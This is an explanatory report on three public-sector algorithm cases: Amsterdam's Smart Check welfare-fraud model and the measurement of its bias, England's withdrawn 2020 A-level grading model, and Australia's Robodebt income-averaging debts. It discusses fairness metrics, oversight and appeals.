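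Amsterdam had reason to be careful with fraud-detection software. A national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

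Smart Check was supposed to send fewer people to investigators, who would find errors in a larger share of the cases they received. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that officials also wanted to protect applicants from debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the excess. In one document, the city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

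The city chose an explainable boosting machine, one of the interpretable models that Rudin recommends. Such a model learns a separate curve for each input, and sometimes for a pair of inputs, then adds up the values from the curves. Anyone with the model can see how much an applicant's assets or earlier benefit claims raised the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including assets, income, housing situation, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee there checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and someone in another department decided on the benefit.

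The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had misjudged one group more often than another, the model could learn to repeat their mistakes. The files were also unrepresentative. Investigators had found more than half of them worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city conceded that "worth investigating" was partly a matter of interpretation.

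### The recipients object

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, records the council's reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk. It also objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that processing so much personal data to find them was therefore disproportionate.

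The developers cut the number of variables and removed age, then carried on. The council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. But removing variables answered only the first objection, since the argument from the 3% would apply equally to a model without any bias.

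### Four ways to count a wrong flag

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-investigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to establish which flags were wrong. Whether the model looked biased, and against whom, depended on how one counted. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

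| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those with sound applications | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be a mistake when the applicant was Dutch. As in the loan example, this split follows arithmetically from a difference in how often the two groups' applications had real faults.

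Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too closely tied to the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because investigators need to check only the flagged applications. To calculate a false positive rate, they would also have to find out how many of the other applications were sound.

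However, a model can wrongly flag the same share of each group and still put innocent people in one group at greater risk. The figures in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones were sound. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applications in each group, it would have met the city's standard. Yet among applicants who had made no mistake, the chance of being flagged would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants.

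The first version did badly by the city's own measure. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Nobody could have seen these differences in the model's 15 curves, because none of the curves is for nationality or sex. The analysts had to add that information from elsewhere and count the wrongly flagged people in each group.

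They also measured the caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before automating a task. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, and were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the project would end if it could not correct the bias. It turned to reweighting, which changes how much each training file counts without altering the files. Suppose there are 100 files from Western applicants, 40 of them faulty, and 100 from non-Western applicants, 60 of them faulty. The team could count each faulty Western file as 1.25 files and each faulty non-Western file as 0.83, and reverse the weights for the sound ones. Each group would then count as 50 faulty and 50 sound files. A model trained on them would be less likely to treat an input that is common among non-Western applicants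 as a warning sign.

After Amsterdam weighted its files in these directions, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

Reweighting substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The bias against men, which the team had not tried to correct, remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made the difference larger. The city did not know this because its bias analysis never looked at whether applicants had children, and Lighthouse Reports found it later.

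### Outside review

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on data protection and human rights. In spring 2023 it listed Smart Check in the national algorithm register, where it told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

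Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, disagreed. In a letter to officials, he wrote that reweighting by nationality could reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave, for example, migrant women worse off. If the city fixed that, the same problem might affect migrant women in certain postcodes, and each smaller group would be harder to test. The finding about parents supports the general point that bias can persist in any group nobody thought to check.

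Amsterdam's elected council had little say at this stage. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt officials should have asked the council instead of just informing it.

### The pilot

Between spring and late summer 2023, the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but the city says it began in April.

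The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations and to be better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Instead, it increased the number of investigations and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding those applications. Bias also returned, mostly against the groups that the first version had favoured.

| Stage | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
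|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | women |
| Original model | non-Dutch, by about 30% | men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model in tests | about equal | men, much as before |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | women, by 22% |

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a milder account of the city's final evaluation than Lighthouse Reports does. It says the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more reliable on performance because it used counts of correct and incorrect flags that the city had extracted from the pilot data. On bias, the two accounts differ less than they seem to because of the size of the pilot.

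The sources also disagree about whether people screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article reports that a human reviewed each one, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which left the city nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot's design was weak. The city could have had caseworkers screen a random half of the applications to compare how the two methods treated similar people in the same months.

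### Why the bias changed direction

The model probably went wrong partly because it was trained on files in which more than half the applications were faulty, then used on a population in which far fewer were. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 live applications have a real fault, and that the model flags 44% of faulty applications and 26% of sound ones, as the original version did for Dutch applicants. It would then flag 31 applications correctly and about 240 wrongly. Nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes, compared with four in ten in the figures above. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

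The reversal is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. The smaller number of faulty applications cannot account for it alone. As the example of the equal 14% shares showed, a model can meet the city's standard and still be more likely to flag a sound non-Dutch application than a sound Dutch one. Most live applicants had made no mistake, so that difference should have produced a gap against non-Dutch people, but the pilot found a gap against Dutch people.

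The reweighting itself may have overcorrected. Nationality was not an input to the model, so the new weights worked only through inputs that correlated with nationality in the old files. If those correlations were weaker or different among people who applied in 2023, the correction would no longer have matched the bias it was meant to cancel. The labels may have shifted too, because investigators decided whether a flag was wrong, and the city had admitted that their judgements were subjective.

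Chance may also explain at least the difference between women and men. Suppose the pilot covered 800 people of each sex and the model wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men, a gap of 22%. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in nine. Chance may be a less likely explanation for the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial. A pilot of this size could show that the model had not clearly achieved the promised equality, but it was too small to give precise results for several groups, let alone for the combinations that worried de Zwart.

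### The decision to stop

De Koning acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to refine it. In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Members of the city council endorsed the decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

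Groot Wassink had set the condition that the city be able to rule out unintended discrimination, and the model did not meet it. The caseworkers took over again without having to meet the same condition, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

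Stopping was still defensible. The pilot gave no good evidence that the model was better than the caseworkers, and replacing one biased process with another at considerable expense would have helped nobody. But the measurements of the caseworkers were among the project's most useful results, and the city could act on them without any model.

### Did oversight work?

Amsterdam followed the steps that advocates of design oversight recommend. Officials looked for bias before the model affected anyone, corrected what they found, tried the corrected version on a limited scale, and were able and willing to stop it. The readable model, favourable reviews and successful laboratory tests all supported deployment, and only the check of live outcomes gave officials a reason to stop. If the city had gone straight from testing the reweighted model to using it routinely, it might have believed for years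 that it had solved the problem.

The check also held up partly under outside scrutiny. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent it their tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement that it knows of. The journalists had to trust the city's calculations, which a zero-knowledge proof could in principle have confirmed. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

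The Participation Council thought the city should never have reached the testing stage. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said possible discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the group had opposed the pilot. De Zwart would have preferred an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). A month later Amnesty International called for a ban on all risk profiling by government algorithms, as van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*, an article for the Dutch magazine Binnenlands Bestuur. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has reviewed systems for government ministries, would instead allow profiling of welfare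 recipients under strictly defined conditions.

The council was right that the city had skipped the question of whether scoring every applicant is a proportionate way to find the few who cheat. Bias testing could not settle that question, and if the pilot had gone well, the city would presumably have expanded the model without addressing it. Only testing could confirm the council's forecast of bias, however, and its members did not foresee that the bias would be against Dutch applicants. The objection to the model's purpose should therefore have gone to the elected council in 2022, before the city spent another year and a half on the model. Elected members might have overruled the recipients, but they would have had to explain why publicly. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, has proposed making such a public justification a condition of using an algorithm.

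Better remedies for individuals would not have persuaded the recipients to accept the model either. Research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in development. Amsterdam did involve them, and they changed the list of variables, but they had no power over whether the project went ahead.

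### Assessments that the law requires

Amsterdam carried out its human rights assessment voluntarily. Amnesty International (2023) criticised the Dutch government because neither this assessment nor the algorithm register was binding, and called for a compulsory test for public bodies.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has for years required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated system. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and effects. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside peer review and a final decision by a human. The department must publish the result. The directive does not bind Canadian cities or provinces.

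Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and some private companies, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify a supervisory authority. The Act's high-risk list includes software that helps authorities judge eligibility for welfare, so it would probably cover a model like Smart Check. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for listed systems to as late as December 2027. Colorado went further and repealed its impact assessment requirement before the requirement took effect.

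Either assessment would have made Amsterdam write down the model's purpose and expected harms early, and Canada's would also have made the answers public. Neither gives the people affected a veto. Amsterdam's paperwork was thorough and sincere, but it still described the model to the public as fairer than the caseworkers. An assessment completed before first use can include only the test results so far, so it needs to set a date for repeating the tests on live cases and name an official who must stop the system if the results are bad.

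## Withdrawing calculated exam grades in England in 2020

In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used a statistical model to calculate A-level grades for a whole year group at once, without a trial period like the one Amsterdam used to decide whether to expand its model. Ofqual released the grades on 13 August and withdrew them on 17 August. English pupils usually take A-levels at 18, most often in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and universities offer places on condition that applicants get particular grades.

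The government had cancelled the summer's exams on 18 March because of Covid-19. It wanted each pupil to get the grade they would most likely have achieved, and the overall pattern of grades to resemble that of other years. The model Ofqual chose was not secret or especially complex, but pupils still objected to it, and a fuller explanation would not have resolved their main objection.

### How the model worked

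For each subject, teachers sent the exam boards a grade for every pupil and a list ranking the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual asked for both because research suggests that teachers compare pupils well but tend to predict grades that are too high.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the calculation, which worked as follows for most classes.

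1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, and work out what share of pupils reached each grade or better.
2. Look up how pupils across the country with similar GCSE results (from exams at 16) have done in the subject. Use this to estimate the grades of the school's earlier pupils and of its current ones.
3. If the current pupils have the better estimate, raise the school's past shares by the difference. If they have the worse one, lower them.
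4. Hand out the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order.
5. Turn each pupil's position into a mark, and set national grade boundaries that keep each subject's results close to a national prediction.

The third step follows a short formula:

predicted share = past share + *r* × (estimate for current pupils − estimate for earlier pupils)

*r* is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results the exam boards could trace, in the current or the earlier group, whichever proportion is lower. None of these five steps uses the teachers' grades.

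### A class of twenty

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for an A-level. Of the 60 pupils who took the subject there in the previous three years, three got an A and none got an A*. All 60 had middling GCSE results, in the fifth decile nationally, and so do 19 of the current pupils. The twentieth, Farah, is in the top decile. Her teachers rank her first and give her an A*.

In a table that Ofqual published as an example, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. If the exam boards can trace everyone's GCSE results, the class comes out like this:

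| Grade or better | Past share | Adjustment | Predicted share | Pupils who get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | none |
| A | 5% | +3.6 | 8.6% | 1st and 2nd |
| B | 20% | +3.4 | 23.4% | 3rd to 5th |
| C | 55% | +2.0 | 57.0% | 6th to 11th |
| D | 85% | +0.7 | 85.7% | 12th to 17th |
| E | 95% | +0.1 | 95.1% | 18th and 19th |
| U | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20th |

A share of 1.8% in a class of 20 is 0.36 of a pupil. The model rounds to the nearest whole pupil, so the class gets no A* and Farah gets an A. She would have got the A* if one of the 60 earlier pupils had.

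Her GCSE results do help a classmate, because they raise the expected number of pupils with an A or better from 1 to 1.7. That rounds to 2, so the pupil ranked second gets an A instead of a B. The pupil ranked last fails, whatever grade the teachers gave, because one in twenty pupils in earlier years failed.

The model's figures imply about 36 A*s across 100 classes exactly like this one, but the first four steps produce none. The last step can make up a national shortfall by lowering the boundary for an A*. Whether that raises Farah's grade depends on results in other schools, which she cannot influence.

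Ofqual treated small classes differently because a handful of past results says little about the next pupil. It measured size by combining current and past numbers:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ current pupils + 0.5 ÷ past pupils)

Ofqual used only the model to set the spread of grades for classes with a size above 15, and kept the teachers' grades for those below 5. In between, it blended the two, giving the teachers' grades less weight as size increased. Farah's class has a size of 30, so only the model was used. In a class of three with nine past pupils, the size would be 4.5, and she would have kept her A*.

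### The results of 13 August

Ofqual's figures cover 718,276 A-level grades in England. The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 grades fell by two or more. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) emphasised that 96.4% of the calculated grades were identical to the teachers' or within one grade of them. That figure includes Farah's result, although a single grade can determine whether someone gets a university place.

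Results rose at every type of school, but by different amounts.

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

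The rule for small classes probably explains much of the private schools' lead. Teachers' grades were generous, and Ofqual kept them mainly for small classes, which are more common in private schools and in certain subjects. In Latin, 72% of schools had a class small enough to keep the teachers' grades, and the share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, the figures were 9% and 0.4 points. Ofqual had expected this and could have lowered grades in large classes to keep overall national results steady, but it decided that this would be unfair to the pupils in them. The decision was reasonable, but it left pupils in small classes with an advantage unrelated to their work.

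Whether the model was harder on poorer pupils depends on the comparison. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides pupils into three groups by the deprivation of their neighbourhoods. Compared with teachers' grades, the model cut the share of pupils with a C or better by 10.4 percentage points in the poorest group and 8.3 in the richest. For an A or better, the cut was slightly larger in the richest group, at 11.4 points against 10.4 in the poorest. Ofqual cautions that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged pupils' grades by more, so a larger cut need not be unfair. Compared with 2019, the gap between the richest and poorest groups at C or better narrowed from 7.6 points to 6.4.

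### What the equality analysis measured

Ofqual had checked for bias using 2019 data before it chose the model, and it checked again using the 2020 grades. It found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. It judged this against the pattern of earlier years, because it intended neither to widen nor to narrow the existing gaps between groups.

By that standard, even bright pupils from poor areas did well. Among pupils with high GCSE results, the share of grades at A or better rose from 44.8% to 48.6% in the poorest group, almost exactly the same increase as in the richest. This is good evidence against the claim that the model systematically marked down able pupils from poor areas. However, the analysis does not show whether the right pupils within each group got the grades. If Farah loses an A* and a similar pupil at a stronger school gains one, the group's total stays the same.

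The tests did show problems that could affect schools like Farah's. In A-level biology, the model's predictions were less accurate at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual replied that this did not put those schools at a disadvantage, because some predictions were too high and others too low. That reply addresses unfairness to the school, but not to a pupil whose own grade was too low. In GCSE English, schools' real results had also changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model predicted, which suggests that it would give grades that were too low at schools that were improving quickly.

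No outside body with the power to stop the model had reviewed it. The day before the results came out, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics, said that regulating public bodies' operational use of models was not its role. On 14 August the Royal Statistical Society (2020) still asked the regulator to carry out a review, and it agreed within days, after pupils had received their grades.

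### A fully published method

Ofqual released its technical report on results day. It ran to 319 pages, according to FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* (2020), and included the formulas, a worked example, the thresholds for small classes and the results of the accuracy tests. The exam board Pearson summarised the method in a one-page diagram, *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020). Ofqual had chosen this model over ten others partly because it was easy to explain.

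With the report and her school's data, Farah could reproduce her grade almost exactly. She would learn that the exam board had made no mistake, and that she had missed an A* because nobody at her school had recently got one. The process also came close to procedural regularity, since Ofqual had written the rule into its regulations and all the exam boards applied it. A clearer explanation strengthens her objection, because she objects to the rule itself, which used the results of people she may never have met to decide what she could achieve.

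In AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020), Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society instead blamed a "lack of transparency around the process" for the distress of thousands of students. She had a point about timing. If Ofqual had published the full method in June, statisticians and schools could have worked through cases like Farah's while there was still time to change the rule. By results day, publishing it could only help pupils understand why they had lost out.

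### Appeals without any work to re-mark

In a normal year, a pupil who doubts a grade can ask the exam board to review the exam paper, but in 2020 there was no paper to review. The guidance for families, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), separated appeals against teachers' judgements from appeals about the model. Pupils could not challenge their teachers' grades or rankings on academic grounds, and only a school could appeal to an exam board on their behalf.

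A school could appeal on the grounds that it had sent the wrong data, or that the board had used the wrong data or made a mistake in the calculation. Neither ground would have helped Farah, whose data and calculation were correct. Shortly before results day, Ofqual added a broader ground, that a school's past results were a poor guide to its current pupils. This might have helped her, but only if her school had appealed. Even then, the appeal would have been about whether the school's past results were representative, and no examiner would have assessed her knowledge of the subject.

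Two days before the results, the government promised that pupils could appeal using a mock exam result. This would have been the only ground of appeal based on a pupil's own work. But schools had run mocks under very different conditions, and some had not run any. Ofqual published criteria for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening.

Ofqual also pointed dissatisfied pupils to an extra round of exams in the autumn. Those exams would measure merit directly, but most university courses would have started by then. Ofqual wrote in its summary that "we will never know" whether a pupil would have done better in the cancelled exams.

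### Why the reversal took only four days

Scotland went back to teachers' grades on 11 August, and pupils in England were protesting in the streets. On 17 August Ofqual and the government withdrew the calculated grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each pupil would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. The same rule applied to GCSEs, whose results were due three days later.

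Ofqual could act this quickly because every pupil already had a second grade, decided by their teachers. In June, schools had submitted more than five million grades and rankings to the exam boards for A-levels, GCSEs and related qualifications. The teachers' grades used the same scale as the calculated ones, so the boards only had to compare the two and keep the higher one, without hearings or new evidence. By contrast, Australia took years to undo its Robodebt debts.

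Letting pupils keep the higher grade also meant that nobody's grade went down on 17 August, whereas voiding the visa draw had taken places away from its first winners.

However, Ofqual had collected the stored grades as inputs to its calculation, not to be awarded directly. It had not given schools a common standard, and it knew that some had been much more generous than others. Schools that had given every pupil the benefit of the doubt gained much more from the reversal than schools that had kept their grades in line with past results. An organisation that keeps an alternative decision in reserve should therefore check beforehand that it could defend using that decision.

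### The costs

The reversal raised grades by more than any previous year-on-year change. Pupils kept the better of two grades, so the final results were at least as high as those in the last column here.

| Share of A-level grades | 2019 exams | Calculated grades | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| A or better | 25.2% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| B or better | 51.1% | 53.8% | 64.9% |
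| C or better | 75.5% | 78.0% | 87.0% |

The share of grades at A or above changed by about one percentage point between 2018 and 2019. The reversal alone raised it by ten points, or more than 70,000 grades.

Universities had spent the four days confirming places, rejecting applicants whose grades were too low and giving their places to others. Many of the rejected applicants now had the grades they needed. Universities could not fairly take places back from the people who had just accepted them, so popular courses had too many students. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but it could not create laboratories or hospital placements in a few weeks, and some universities asked applicants to wait until 2021.

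Those deferred students took places that the next year group would otherwise have competed for. Pupils in 2021 had no exams either, and their teachers awarded an A or better for more than 44% of entries. Ofqual then brought grades down in two stages, and by 2023 the share of top grades was close to its 2019 level. A pupil who left school in 2019 or 2023 may therefore have lower grades than an equally able one who left in between, and employers may not know to allow for the difference.

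### Was the model more accurate than the teachers?

Ofqual's main defence was that unadjusted teachers' grades would have been less accurate and less fair. Almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day, but in any real exam some pupils have a bad day. On average, the teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than the 2019 results, and the calculated grades were about a tenth of a grade higher. These averages come from adding up the differences at every grade, including the lower grades not shown in the table.

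The model did better on national totals, but Ofqual had built it to match those totals. Accuracy for individual pupils is harder to establish. When Ofqual ran the model on 2019 data, it predicted the exact grade for 68% of entries in history, the highest figure, 65% in biology, 61% in mathematics and 50% in French. The lowest figure was 27%, in Italian, where classes are often so small that Ofqual used teachers' grades in 2020. Ofqual assumed in these tests that schools would rank their pupils perfectly, so actual accuracy was probably lower.

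Ofqual argued that this was broadly comparable to ordinary marking, in which examiners often give a different grade than a senior examiner would. But another examiner can correct a marking error by rereading what the pupil wrote, and no one could correct Farah's grade that way.

Ofqual could not run the same test on the teachers' grades because it had no comparable grades from earlier years. But if the 2020 pupils were about as able as those of 2019, and teachers were rarely wrong by more than one grade, a rough estimate is that about half of the teachers' grades were too high. The model may well have been right more often than the teachers, at least in the large subjects.

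That would justify using the model to set national standards, but it does not justify giving Farah an A. People read an exam grade as a judgement of one person's work, and a prediction that is right for most pupils gives the others no reason to accept their results. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) says that a public backlash is now a real risk "regardless of how 'right' the algorithm may be". Its review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, says that the regulators in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used broadly similar methods. They abandoned their models too, because of what the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* describes as "significant inconsistencies" in the results.

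Ofqual could have made better use of the teachers' grades before results day. The exam boards held the teacher's grade and the model's grade for every pupil, along with most pupils' GCSE results. They could have listed the results that the model had lowered by two or more grades, about 25,000 in all, and the pupils like Farah whose GCSE results were far better than their school's record. They could then have asked schools for evidence of those pupils' work. Reviewing that many cases in a few weeks would have been difficult, and the evidence would have varied in quality. But the review would have given the pupils whose calculated grades were most likely to be wrong a decision based on their own work, without raising everyone else's grades.

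## Cancelling Australia's Robodebt debts

The Australian government used a formula to claim welfare debts from July 2015 to November 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It kept using the formula for more than two years after tribunal members began ruling that it did not prove the debts, whereas Ofqual withdrew its calculated grades after four days. The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Murphy (2021), the judge in a later class action, gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* and calls the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

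### A year's income in 26 equal parts

People who receive benefits from Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, report their earnings every fortnight. Since July 2010, the law has applied the income test to each fortnight separately, so someone with irregular work may be entitled to a full payment in one fortnight and nothing in the next. The tax office's data shows only the total that an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year.

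Robodebt dealt with this difference by averaging income. The software divided the employer's total by the number of fortnights in the period, 26 for a full year, and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported while on benefits, the software calculated an overpayment.

Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then claims benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

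| Income per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she reported to Centrelink | not on benefits | A$0 |
| What the software assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The software assigns A$1,000 of undeclared income to every fortnight that Mia was on benefits. This example uses round figures instead of the real rates, with a benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000, Mia would have been entitled to only A$100. The software therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of thirteen fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,850. She owes nothing, because her reports and her employer's total were both accurate and the software assigned her earnings to the wrong fortnights.

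Averaging gives the right income for each fortnight only if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), repeating an official inquiry's account, reports that the system often averaged income over the employment period the employer had given. If Mia's employer had recorded the date she left, the software would have placed all her income in the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Accurate dates would not have helped casual workers whose hours varied, and Murphy points out that many people on benefits do that kind of work.

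### How the burden of proof moved

Data matching and averaging both predated Robodebt, according to BTW Media. Under the older process, a compliance officer investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt largely removed that investigation, especially after the process moved online in 2016, although later versions brought some staff back.

The software sent the person a letter saying that the tax office's information differed from what they had reported, and set a deadline to confirm or correct it. If the person did not reply, or could not supply enough evidence, the software applied their average income and sent a demand for a specific sum. The government could then take the money from tax refunds, bank accounts or future benefits, add a penalty, and use private debt collectors. At the peak in 2017, the government was issuing 20,000 debt notices a week, according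 to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

The government could now claim money from people without showing what they had earned, leaving them to prove that they had not earned the income it attributed to them. Someone who had moved house and never saw the first letter was treated like someone who had hidden a job. Murphy found that even people who replied often struggled to get payslips and bank statements from years earlier. The reviews reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The department could have written to employers and banks itself, as tdunlop points out in *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster*.

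The debt letters mentioned a right to review, but according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023), they did not explain the basis of the debt. The people who had to challenge a debt therefore could not tell whether it was wrong, even though the formula used to calculate it takes only one sentence to state.

### Legal advice that Cabinet did not see

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging income might not comply with the law, which was based on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told two ministers in a written briefing that the plan would need new legislation. One of them, the future prime minister Scott Morrison, signed the briefing and agreed that officials should develop the proposal.

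By 3 March, the Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that officials expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes this history from the Royal Commission into the scheme. The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison has rejected the finding.

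*Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) places much of the responsibility on the heads of the in-house legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts. The lawyers had examined the design and identified its main defect at the right time, but they had no power to stop the scheme, or even to ensure that Cabinet read their advice.

### Winning a case without changing the rule

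People who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set the debt aside. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave his first Robodebt ruling in March 2017, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. By 30 May the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. Pro Bono Australia cites Guardian reporting on 76 other cases in which tribunal members set debts aside because Centrelink's calculations could not lawfully support them.

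The reason for these rulings mattered more than their number, because the tribunal members held that an average could not establish what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. This was equally true of every debt based on averaging alone. If a tribunal had instead cancelled a debt because someone misread a payslip, other debts might still have been sound.

Legally, however, each ruling cancelled only one debt. The government could have appealed the rulings if it disagreed with them or changed the formula if it accepted them, but it did neither, as the minister Bill Shorten later complained in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's higher level, which published its rulings. The first level generally did not, so other recipients and their lawyers had little chance of learning about its rulings. Pro Bono Australia interprets the decision not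 to appeal as a sign that the department lacked confidence in its position.

The department also had little financial reason to appeal. The 76 cases in the Guardian's count amount to about one for every 5,700 people with an averaged debt, so the department could lose them all and still collect from almost everyone else.

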